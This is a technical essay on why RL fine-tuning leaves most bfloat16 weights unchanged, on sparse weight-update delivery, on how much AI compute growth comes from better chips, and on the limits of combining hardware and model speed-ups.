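Mukherjee and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning changes few weights because the model trains on text close to what it already writes, and making that text more likely takes little change. In their tests, supervised training on the model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO left about 7% unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar, but 81% when the model had already learned from the same data. Removing the usual limits on how far the model can drift made almost no difference. However, some of these comparisons used published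 models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

The other explanation is rounding. Near 0.05, bfloat16 values are 0.000244 apart. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step changes a weight by about 0.000003. A weight that starts exactly on a stored value has to move half the distance to the next one, or 0.000122, before it rounds differently. One step covers about a fortieth of that, so the stored weight stays the same. In *bf16 absorbs RL-scale updates*, an interactive demonstration, a step of this size changes none of 256 sample weights.

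The trainer keeps small updates by adding them up in a 32-bit master copy of each weight, like the hidden copy used to train binary networks. If every update went in the same direction, the stored value would change after 41 steps and then about every 81 steps. With many weights at different points in this cycle, about 1.2% would change at any one step.

The values a weight can take are closer together when the weight is small. Near 0.0005 they are only 0.000004 apart, so a single update of 0.000003 can change the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that updates of this size mainly affect weights below about 0.0008. In the five models they examined, roughly 95 to 98% of the weights were larger than that. The size of the gradient has little effect on the size of the update, because AdamW divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size. This usually keeps the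 update close to the learning rate.

Direct measurements support this account. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradient entries were non-zero, while about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same at each step. Hu and colleagues counted the changes in a 30-billion-parameter model in different number formats:

| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
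| FP16 | 2.43% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so it registers smaller changes. Every row used the same training algorithm. The 32-bit copy was not sparse, which is evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that most weights received no update at all.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, so that more updates were large enough to change the stored weights. The sparsity largely disappeared, although the model was still learning from its own attempts. They also cite another team's experiment, in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity. Training a model on familiar text, such as its own attempts, is therefore not enough to keep the stored weights unchanged.

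Training on text that the model could have written itself may help explain why reinforcement learning changes so few weights. Successive updates to a weight may partly cancel, so the weight takes longer to reach a rounding boundary. Reinforcement learning also needs small updates to remain stable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, learning rates above about 0.000005 destabilised training. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses a higher learning rate, which probably partly explains why it changes many more weights.

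Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's structure also steers the updates towards certain weights, so rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five existing models trained from the same original with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When they rotated the weights of some layers in another model without changing its output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

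But rounding could produce some of this pattern by itself, because small weights change most easily and runs from the same original model start with the same small weights. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but it doesn't separate the effect of their structure from that of their size, because rotating a layer also changes which weights are small.

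### Why 1% a step is not 1% a run

About 1% of the stored weights change in a single step, and 5 to 30% differ between the original model and the final one, after hundreds or thousands of steps.

Many of the same weights change repeatedly, so fewer weights change overall than if each step changed a random selection. If a different random 1% changed at each step, 63% of the weights would have changed at least once after 100 steps. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one. Other weights cross a rounding boundary and then cross back. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of the weights differed from their starting values after eight steps.

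*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the share of weights changed since the start grows as training continues. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this share level off at about 20% in their PRIME run, but Zhu and colleagues counted more than 60% in a model trained for over 3,000 steps.

The measured share of changed weights also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the test misses some real changes among the weights that change most easily. Zhu and colleagues used a test that adjusts to the size of the weight, and found that reinforcement learning changed between 8 and 64% of the weights across a set of models that included newer ones.

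### Training a random 1%

If reinforcement learning depended on a special subnetwork, training a random selection of weights should work badly. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models. In each run, they trained a random 1% of the weights and froze the rest. They trained base models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, and an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model on sorting names alphabetically.

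Training only a random selection of weights matched or exceeded full training for nearly all of the 20 selections tested. Any two selections shared about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. Results held up fairly well when as few as 0.05% of the weights were trained, but became much worse at 0.01%. Training a random selection also worked better than training only the first or last layer.

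Training a subnetwork like the one Mukherjee and colleagues found may therefore be enough, but not necessary. Ordinary training tends to change certain weights, but changing many other sets can produce the same improvement. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that this is because each step needs to move the model in only a few useful directions, which a random set of weights can approximate. They estimated about 44 such directions for the sorting task. A nearly full-rank update could still get most of its effect from so few directions.

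Zhu and colleagues found that models learned more slowly when they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions than when they trained only the other half. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting a learned selection of fewer than 0.05% of the weights to zero matched full fine-tuning on the largest models tested, which had up to 8 billion weights.

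The random-selection experiments lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and training collapsed more often than when all the weights were trainable. The 1% selections also needed a learning rate 100 times higher, which makes most updates large enough not to be lost to rounding. The program still computed gradients for every weight and discarded 99% of them, so the saving was in optimiser memory. Random selection could also reduce traffic between the trainer and the inference machines. If both generate the same selection from a shared seed, the trainer can send the new values without their positions.

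### Sending only the weights that changed

With ordinary training, the program compares the 16-bit weights before and after a step and sends the inference machine the position and new value of each weight that changed. That machine overwrites only those weights, and its copy then matches the trainer's 16-bit version bit for bit. Changes too small to alter a 16-bit weight accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit copy until they are large enough to alter it.

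*Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), from the model and dataset host Hugging Face, describes an open implementation of sparse updates. A full copy of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights takes 1.2 GB. If 1% of the weights change, an update contains 6 million entries, each with 2 bytes for the value and 4 for the position, for a total of 36 MB. The actual update files were 20 to 35 MB.

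By default, every tenth delivery is a full copy, so a new inference machine can start from it and apply the later changes. One full copy and nine small files total about 1.45 GB, compared with 12 GB for ten full copies. The average saving is therefore about eightfold, unless the storage service can avoid resending parts of the full copies.

The trainer uploads the changes to shared storage while the inference machines keep writing attempts with the old weights. These machines stop only to download and apply the changes. In a sample log from the post, delivery took 9.4 seconds, and inference paused for 1.1 of them. The team also tried to use the optimiser's records to predict which weights would change, but this found only about 30% of them. The trainer therefore keeps an extra 16-bit copy of the model for the comparison.

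Storing the gaps between changed weights instead of their full positions makes the files smaller. When 1% of the weights change, the gaps average 100 positions, so each one usually fits in one byte, while a full position takes four. Miahi and Belilovsky combined this with general-purpose compression and tested it over the public internet. When they trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and coding, they sent 108 MB per delivery instead of 14 GB, about 130 times less. Hu and colleagues report reductions of 60 to 101 times for models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

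Skipping whole matrices would save very little, even in a mixture-of-experts model. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, 98% of the experts' weight matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive steps, so the program has to look for changes weight by weight.

The same rounding test can reduce traffic between trainers. Miahi and Belilovsky ran four trainers separately for four or eight steps at a time, as in DiLoCo, but each trainer then sent only the changes large enough to alter a 16-bit weight. It kept the rest for the next round, a technique called error feedback. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each trainer's message from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the final accuracy in mathematics was about the same as with DiLoCo.

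Companies have used sparse delivery on much larger models. Hugging Face cites a measurement by Fireworks, an inference company, on a model with a trillion weights. The average update was 20.3 GiB, about 2% of the full 1,024 GiB. Hugging Face also describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sends compressed changes between data centres in different regions through shared storage. *Delta Weight Sync* documents a similar feature for vLLM, a widely used inference program, when training and inference run in different clusters.

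### How much time this saves

The time saved depends on the connection. The table uses the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between deliveries, the interval in one of Miahi and Belilovsky's calculations. It assumes that the machines wait during each delivery and leaves out encoding time.

| Connection | Sending 14 GB | Sending 108 MB | Speed-up of the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
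| 0.1 Gb/s | 1,120 s | 8.6 s | 20 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 112 s | 0.9 s | 3.2 times |
| 10 Gb/s | 11 s | 0.09 s | 1.2 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.1 s | 0.01 s | 1.02 times |

If the machines can keep working during a delivery, the speed gain is smaller, but new attempts still come from a more recent model.

For very large models, most published figures give file sizes and delivery times, not idle time saved. Hu and colleagues list about 1 second for their method on a model of roughly a terabyte. They list at most 10 and 20 seconds for two systems that send all the weights, and 740 seconds for a third. They took the other systems' figures from public reports, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face estimates that sparse delivery would cut the pause for a 405-billion-parameter model from about 8 seconds to 2 inside a fast cluster, but it did not test a model of that size.

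Sending only the changed weights does not reduce the arithmetic of inference or training. The trainer still runs the full forward and backward passes and updates almost every weight in its 32-bit copy. Sparse delivery can let a developer use cheaper connections or machines in distant data centres, but it can hardly speed up training in a well-connected cluster that already spends nearly all its time computing.

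## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips?

Computing capacity grows when companies buy more chips or get better chips for the same money, but not when they send fewer weights. Since 2024, better chips seem to account for about two fifths of the growth and higher spending for the rest. The share from better chips depends a good deal on how one counts computing power, and it is probably higher for AI agents that work through very long texts.

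### Three ways to count operations

The simplest measure of a chip is its peak speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. The figure means little without the number format, because most chips perform about twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits.

Epoch AI's database *AI chip sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents to add them up. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes major AI labs now use this format widely for inference and training.

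Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has the same TPP as one that performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 8,000 trillion bit-operations a second.

Suppose a new chip runs 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed as its predecessor but adds circuits that run 4-bit arithmetic at twice the 8-bit speed. Its advertised peak doubles, while its H100-equivalents and its TPP stay the same. If the 4-bit circuits instead run at three times the 8-bit speed, TPP rises by half and H100-equivalents still don't change.

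Nvidia's GB300 is this last kind of chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) lists the 4-bit speeds of 72-GPU racks. The other Blackwell speeds in the table follow from the usual ratios between formats. All speeds are per GPU, in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100-equivalents | TPP relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1 | 1 |
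| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

A developer who moves from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on a GB200 gets ten times as many operations a second. In both H100-equivalents and TPP, the GB200 counts as 2.5 times an H100. The remaining factor of four comes from the shorter numbers, so growth figures in these units leave out most of what few-bit formats contribute.

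### What peak speed misses

The GB300 performs 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200, but both can read 8 TB a second from memory, so decode for one user would be about equally fast on either chip. The GB300's main advantage for inference is its larger memory (288 GB against 186 GB), which is not included in any of the three measures. Epoch AI says H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where speed is usually limited by arithmetic.

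Long texts make memory even more important. For Llama 3 8B, a text of 262,000 tokens needs a KV cache of about 34 GB. Alongside the model's 16-bit weights, an H100 has room for one such cache, a GB200 for four and a GB300 for seven. The GB300 could therefore serve seven times as many users with texts this long as the H100, although it counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Emberson and Sevilla estimated the same effect for all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million. They assumed that every GPU ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and produced answers of 1,000 tokens. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, they could produce only 500 million, 40 times less, although their peak speed was the same.

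To make the estimate realistic, they fitted their model to 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. The runs reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time GPUs spend exchanging data with each other.

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and communication between chips into account as well as FLOP/s. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the index in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, if each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, a GB300 is worth eight H200s. (The H200 is an H100 with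 more and faster memory.)

Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that their combined capacity for agentic work grew 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1, according to iXBT) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity but only half of the peak speed. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of the agentic capacity.

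The range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the makers shipped, but not possible errors in the index itself, which leaves out how well the software works. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. The 4.6-fold growth is unaffected if older chips also reach half, but the true growth is smaller if their more mature software brings them closer to their limits.

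A benchmark reported in Forkast suggests that the index may instead understate the difference between generations. A rack of GB300s served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s did, at 20 tokens a second for each agent. Since a GB300 draws more power than an H200, the difference per GPU would be even larger. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark's use of a very large model, which leaves a small server little memory for caches.

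No single index can suit all agents, either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that how much arithmetic an agent needs per byte of bandwidth or memory varies widely with its task, the model's architecture and the number format. A chatbot with short conversations would gain less from the GB300 than Epoch AI's agents do.

### How fast the totals have grown

The main estimates measure different things over different periods:

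| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of a single chip | 1.36 times | long-term trend, as of October 2024 |
| TPP per dollar of the chips sold | 1.49 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power sold each quarter | about 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| 8-bit speed of all chips sold so far | 2.6 times | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Agentic inference capacity of all chips sold so far | 4.6 times | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

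The first figure comes from Epoch AI, which Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, chip speed doubles every 2.3 years. Heffernan also cites a 2026 study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues that covers only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by about 62% a year. Both figures exclude any gain from shorter number formats.

For the second figure, Epoch AI took 24 kinds of chip and divided the total TPP sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so chips that sold more had more effect on the average. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

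Performance per dollar has grown at much the same average rate over a longer period. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance and costs more than five times as much, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. That is growth of about 49% a year over nine years.

The third figure comes from Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It measures new sales, while the last two rows of the table measure everything sold up to a given date. A running total can grow faster than sales for a while, but not permanently. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. Epoch AI therefore expects the total's growth to slow.

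Emberson and Sevilla project a lower long-run rate of 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size. They estimate that the world's AI arithmetic grows 3.4 times a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1 times. Memory is the bottleneck for long texts today, so capacity could grow at nearly the higher rate for a while, but arithmetic would eventually become the limit. Li's 4.6 comes from a single year, in which Blackwell chips were replacing a generation with much less memory.

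### Dividing the growth between money and chips

If companies buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, their spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

The two factors multiply, so dividing the credit between them requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

share of better chips = log 1.49 ÷ log 2.5 = 0.44

Better chips account for a little over 40% of the growth and spending for a little under 60%. The chips' share would be 34% at the low end of the confidence interval (1.36) and 55% at the high end (1.66).

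This calculation combines a trend that starts in 2023 with one that starts in 2024. The units probably differ too, since Epoch AI usually measures sales in 8-bit H100-equivalents and price-performance in TPP. Its table of quarterly spending and performance per dollar makes a more consistent calculation possible. Adding up the quarters of each year gives the following:

| | 2024 compared with 2023 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
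|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| TPP per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| TPP bought | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Share of growth from better chips | 15% | 57% |

In 2024, companies mostly bought more of the same chips, and spending rose from $39 billion to $120 billion. In 2025, spending rose to $196 billion, and most of the growth came from Blackwell. The average of two fifths is therefore a poor guide to any single year, and in a year between two generations of chips, companies could again mostly buy more of the same ones.

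Four-bit arithmetic also raises the 2025 figure. Epoch AI appears to rate each chip by the format that gives the highest TPP, since its numbers would otherwise imply that the GB300 is cheaper than the GB200. If the GB300 is rated at its 8-bit speed instead, performance per dollar rose by about 68% in 2025, not 91%. On that basis, between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, computing power sold grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, performance per dollar by 1.5 and spending by 1.8. Better chips then account for 42% of the growth, so the simple calculation is a good approximation for those two years.

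Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in agentic inference. In the year to mid-2026, the world's estimated capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold while the total 8-bit speed of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of 8-bit speed could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work. If better chips accounted for two fifths of the growth in 8-bit speed and all of this extra factor, they accounted for about three fifths of the growth in agentic capacity. This share may be close to an upper limit, because it relies on modelled capacity and an unusually good year for hardware.

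### Whose price counts?

Part of the gain in performance per dollar comes from who designs the chip rather than how well it works. Epoch AI uses the price that each chip's main owner pays. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, that is the selling price, which includes the designer's profit. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, it is what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

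Counting only production costs makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like exceptional bargains. Google's TPU v6e has about 93% of the H100's 8-bit speed, by Epoch AI's conversion, and costs Google around $4,000, compared with about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. It delivers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers more than four times. An outside customer would probably have to pay far more than the production cost, and the figures leave out the markup Google and Amazon charge when they rent the chips out.

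Google and Amazon save money by using the v6e and Trainium2, but as with Ironwood, this is largely because they avoid paying Nvidia's margin. The two chips made up about 7% of spending and 18% of computing power in 2025, and their effect on the overall trend was modest. Without them, performance per dollar would have risen by 81% that year instead of 91%.

Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers for TPUs, which are becoming more common. Epoch AI's data doesn't yet include direct sales to outside buyers. Once it does, the market price may replace production cost for some of these chips.

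Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful, and better chips supplied a little over a quarter of the growth. The shift to Ironwood can't add much more, because 800,000 Ironwoods would amount to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, so nearly all the chips shipped must already have been Ironwoods or something equally fast.

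### Per dollar, per chip or per watt

The share of growth that comes from better chips also depends on which resource one holds fixed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. According to Heffernan, it estimates that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing by a factor of about 1.6. This attributes half of the growth to better chips, but it counts a chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive as an improvement.

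Comparing compute with power capacity gives a different answer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year. Each watt therefore delivered only about 1.33 times as much compute as the year before.

| Resource held fixed | Growth in computing power per year | From more of the resource | From better chips | Share of better chips |
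|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (all chips sold, since 2024) | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.49 times | 44% |
| Number of chips (leading supercomputers) | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 50% |
| Watts (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) | 4 times | 3 times | 1.33 times | 21% |

If electricity becomes harder to obtain than money, the last row matters most. A company with a fixed power supply could expand its computing only as fast as chips become more efficient. At 33% a year, its computing would take almost two and a half years to double.

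The compute used to train frontier models also grows because training runs are getting longer. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that, for models trained since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of chips by 1.4. By this estimate, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

### Why AI gets cheaper faster than chips do

Most AI users pay for tokens rather than chips, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen much faster than the price of computing power.

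Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI report in which the price of having a model answer one question falls about 13-fold a year. The report covers models that score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its measure accounts for both the price per token and the number of tokens the model needs. The data start in 2023, and the estimates for earlier years are extrapolations.

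The result depends heavily on the chosen standard. In another summary of its research, Epoch AI says that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Dividing each rate by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar shows how much hardware could explain:

| Fall in price per year | Left after the hardware gain | Hardware's share |
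|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 6 times | 18% |
| 13 times | 8.7 times | 16% |
| 900 times | about 600 times | 6% |

By this calculation, hardware accounts for less than a fifth of the fall in price. Most of the rest probably comes from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. Better software for serving models and lower profit margins also reduce the price. An operator can keep improving the software for years on chips it already owns.

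The calculation probably understates the contribution of hardware, because it uses peak speed. Agentic work gained a further factor of 1.8 in a year. If performance per dollar for inference rose by that further factor, the hardware gain would be about 2.6 times a year, or 38% of a 13-fold fall. That share is probably too high for a science test, because short questions need far less cache than an agent working on 262,000 tokens. Customers also pay for time on both old and new chips, so better hardware takes time to affect prices.

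The gain from few-bit weights is hard to classify as hardware or software, because the rounding is done in software but much of the speedup depends on the chip. An analyst who counts that speedup as hardware will attribute a larger share of the growth to chips than one who uses TPP.

Prices may not keep falling this quickly for the best models. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them with a fixed model. They expect the most capable models to become more expensive, and users who won't pay more to move to smaller ones. They call their demand estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models that produce most of those tokens.

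### Memory as the present constraint

Memory now makes up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to a May 2026 finding by Somala in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the share is 65%, halving the cost of memory would reduce the total component cost by 32.5%, while halving the cost of everything else would reduce it by 17.5%. The buyer's price would fall by a smaller percentage in either case, because it also includes the designer's margin.

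Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need high-bandwidth memory, advanced logic chips and the packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each these four companies use. When memory is scarce, some of the additional spending on AI chips raises the price of memory instead of buying more chips. A design that gets more arithmetic out of the same silicon does little to ease that shortage.

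By Epoch AI's index, agentic capacity per GPU rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, but will rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the next generation, the Vera Rubin VR200. A Rubin GPU has 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 but the same 288 GB of memory, so it can't hold more long texts at once unless the model or its caches take up fewer bytes.

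## Can the speed-ups be multiplied, and how much is left?

Multiplying the claimed speed-ups from specialised chips, short number formats and sparse models gives a figure far above what a user would see, because each method speeds up only part of the work and a chip's advertised gain often already includes the gain from shorter numbers. Many of the gains can also be made only once.

### Amdahl's law

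Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when a method accelerates only part of a task. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a method makes one part of a task ten times as fast, and that part originally took 80% of the running time. It now takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so the whole task takes 28% and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the task would be only 5 times as fast.

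XNOR-Net's 58-fold gain on one convolution shrank in this way over a whole network. The gain from Groq's first chip also shrank. Golden and colleagues measured single operations running up to 300 times as fast as on an H100, but Groq's service generated tokens with Llama 3.1 8B only about 3.3 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a 300-fold speed-up would shrink to 3.3-fold if the accelerated operations took 70% of the H100's time. The comparison is rough, since 300 was the best case and the online service had delays of its own.

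The law also limits what smaller transistors can do. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates the effect of moving an AI chip from a 12-nanometre manufacturing process to a 3-nanometre one. (The numbers are now names for generations more than measurements.) The chip would have 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits in the same area, running 2.2 times as fast, but its external memory would be no faster. For a workload resembling a transformer, the article's formula gives:

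| What limits the work | Share of original time | Speed-up | New time, as share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 64% | 14.5 | 4.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 1 | 26% |
| Delays | 10% | 2.6 | 3.9% |
| Whole workload | 100% | 2.9 | 34% |

A similar calculation for Nvidia's A100 over the older V100 slightly overestimated the speed-up on five of six networks, so 2.9 may be a little too high. Decoding for a single user is almost entirely memory-bound, so by this reasoning smaller transistors alone would hardly speed it up.

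### Counting the same gain twice

Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, shows a 5,000-fold rise in the inference speed of a single GPU over 12 years. The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second and the B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion. Dally divides the gain roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
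| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping zeros in a regular pattern | 2 |
| More silicon per GPU | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4,800. The 5,000-fold gain already includes the gain from shorter numbers, so multiplying it by four for 4-bit weights would count that gain twice. The factor for skipping zeros applies only to networks with half their weights removed, and the last factor comes from joining two large dies into one GPU. Without those two factors and the one for shorter numbers, the gain is about 37-fold, or 35% a year.

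Accounts of Nvidia's gains divide them differently. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) attributes a factor of 16 in an earlier thousand-fold gain over ten years to number formats, while The Next Platform attributes a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture. Both start from the same talk by Dally. They probably differ in how they count an 8-bit number, which takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one but needs only about a sixteenth of the multiplier circuitry.

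### A chip, four-bit weights and experts together

An estimate of the combined speed-up can start from the dense model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, running on an H100 with texts of about 4,000 tokens. An operator could switch to Google's Ironwood TPU, store the weights in 4 bits and replace the dense model with an equally good mixture-of-experts model.

The headline gain from the chip is a factor of 4.7, which is Ironwood's 8-bit speed divided by the H100's 16-bit speed. The headline gain from four-bit weights is a factor of 4. For the mixture-of-experts model, it is 6.7, the theoretical speed-up Hall reported for an earlier Marin model. Scaling that model down gives about 9.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 1.2 billion. The estimate assumes that each token uses 8 of 256 experts and that the KV cache stays the same size.

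The table compares these headlines with the gains that memory bandwidth would allow during decode, applying the changes one after another.

| Change | Headline gain | Gain for 1 user | Gain for 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood instead of an H100 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4-bit weights | 4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 6.7 | 4.2 | 1.04 |
| All three | about 125 | about 30 | about 3.5 |

Half of the chip's headline gain comes from comparing 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit arithmetic. Decode speed depends on bandwidth, which is only 2.2 times higher. This bandwidth gain multiplies with the other speed-ups, because the time per step is the number of bytes moved divided by the bandwidth.

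Shorter weights and fewer active weights both reduce only the weight traffic, not the cache traffic. With 32 users, the tokens also use different experts, so the chip still reads about 6.5 billion weights at every step. With both reductions in place, the cache accounts for over 80% of the bytes. Storing it in 8 bits would speed up decoding by a further factor of 1.7, more than the 4-bit weights and the experts achieve together.

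These figures are still upper limits. Nrusimha and colleagues' program ran only 1.7 times as fast with 4-bit weights, and using that figure would reduce the single-user total from 30 to about 16. A large mixture-of-experts model would also lose time sending tokens between chips.

### Was the TPU seven years ahead?

Dividing the logarithm of a one-time gain by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the number of years of ordinary progress the gain is worth. Performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, so a tenfold gain is worth 5.8 years. The gain doesn't make later progress faster. A company that becomes ten times more efficient stays ahead by that factor only if it then improves as fast as its competitors.

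When Google announced the TPU, Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that the chip delivered about ten times better performance per watt, "roughly equivalent to fast-forwarding technology about seven years into the future". He equated this with three generations of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Three doublings make a factor of eight. He also said the chip needed fewer transistors per operation because neural networks tolerate lower precision.

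Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that a tenfold gain takes about 10 years in energy efficiency and about 7 in price-performance, both measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Later data suggest a somewhat shorter time for price-performance. At the average rate Epoch AI found between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, the tenfold mark came around 2022. Google's seven years was about right as a description of a single jump.

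Competitors needed much less time to match the TPU's raw speed. The first TPU's peak was 92 trillion operations a second in 2015. On Dally's chart, Nvidia's P100 reached 21 trillion in 2016 and its V100 125 trillion in 2017. The V100 was a larger chip that used more power, so the TPU kept its lead in performance per watt for longer. Nvidia had also made one-time gains, by adding matrix units and support for short numbers. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, 16-bit matrix arithmetic is on average 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same GPU, and 8-bit arithmetic is 13 times as fast. Epoch AI equates such gains with 3 to 9 years of progress.

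A series of one-time gains can look like a steady trend, which seems to describe Nvidia's record fairly well. Such a trend continues only while engineers keep finding new gains.

### What shorter numbers and sparsity have left

Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts weight traffic fourfold. Going from 4 bits to 1 can cut it at most fourfold again, which equals about three and a half years of chip improvement at 49% a year. With ternary weights instead of one-bit weights, the second saving is only about 2.8-fold, and accuracy falls. Once weights are down to one bit, the developer can cut traffic further only by using fewer of them.

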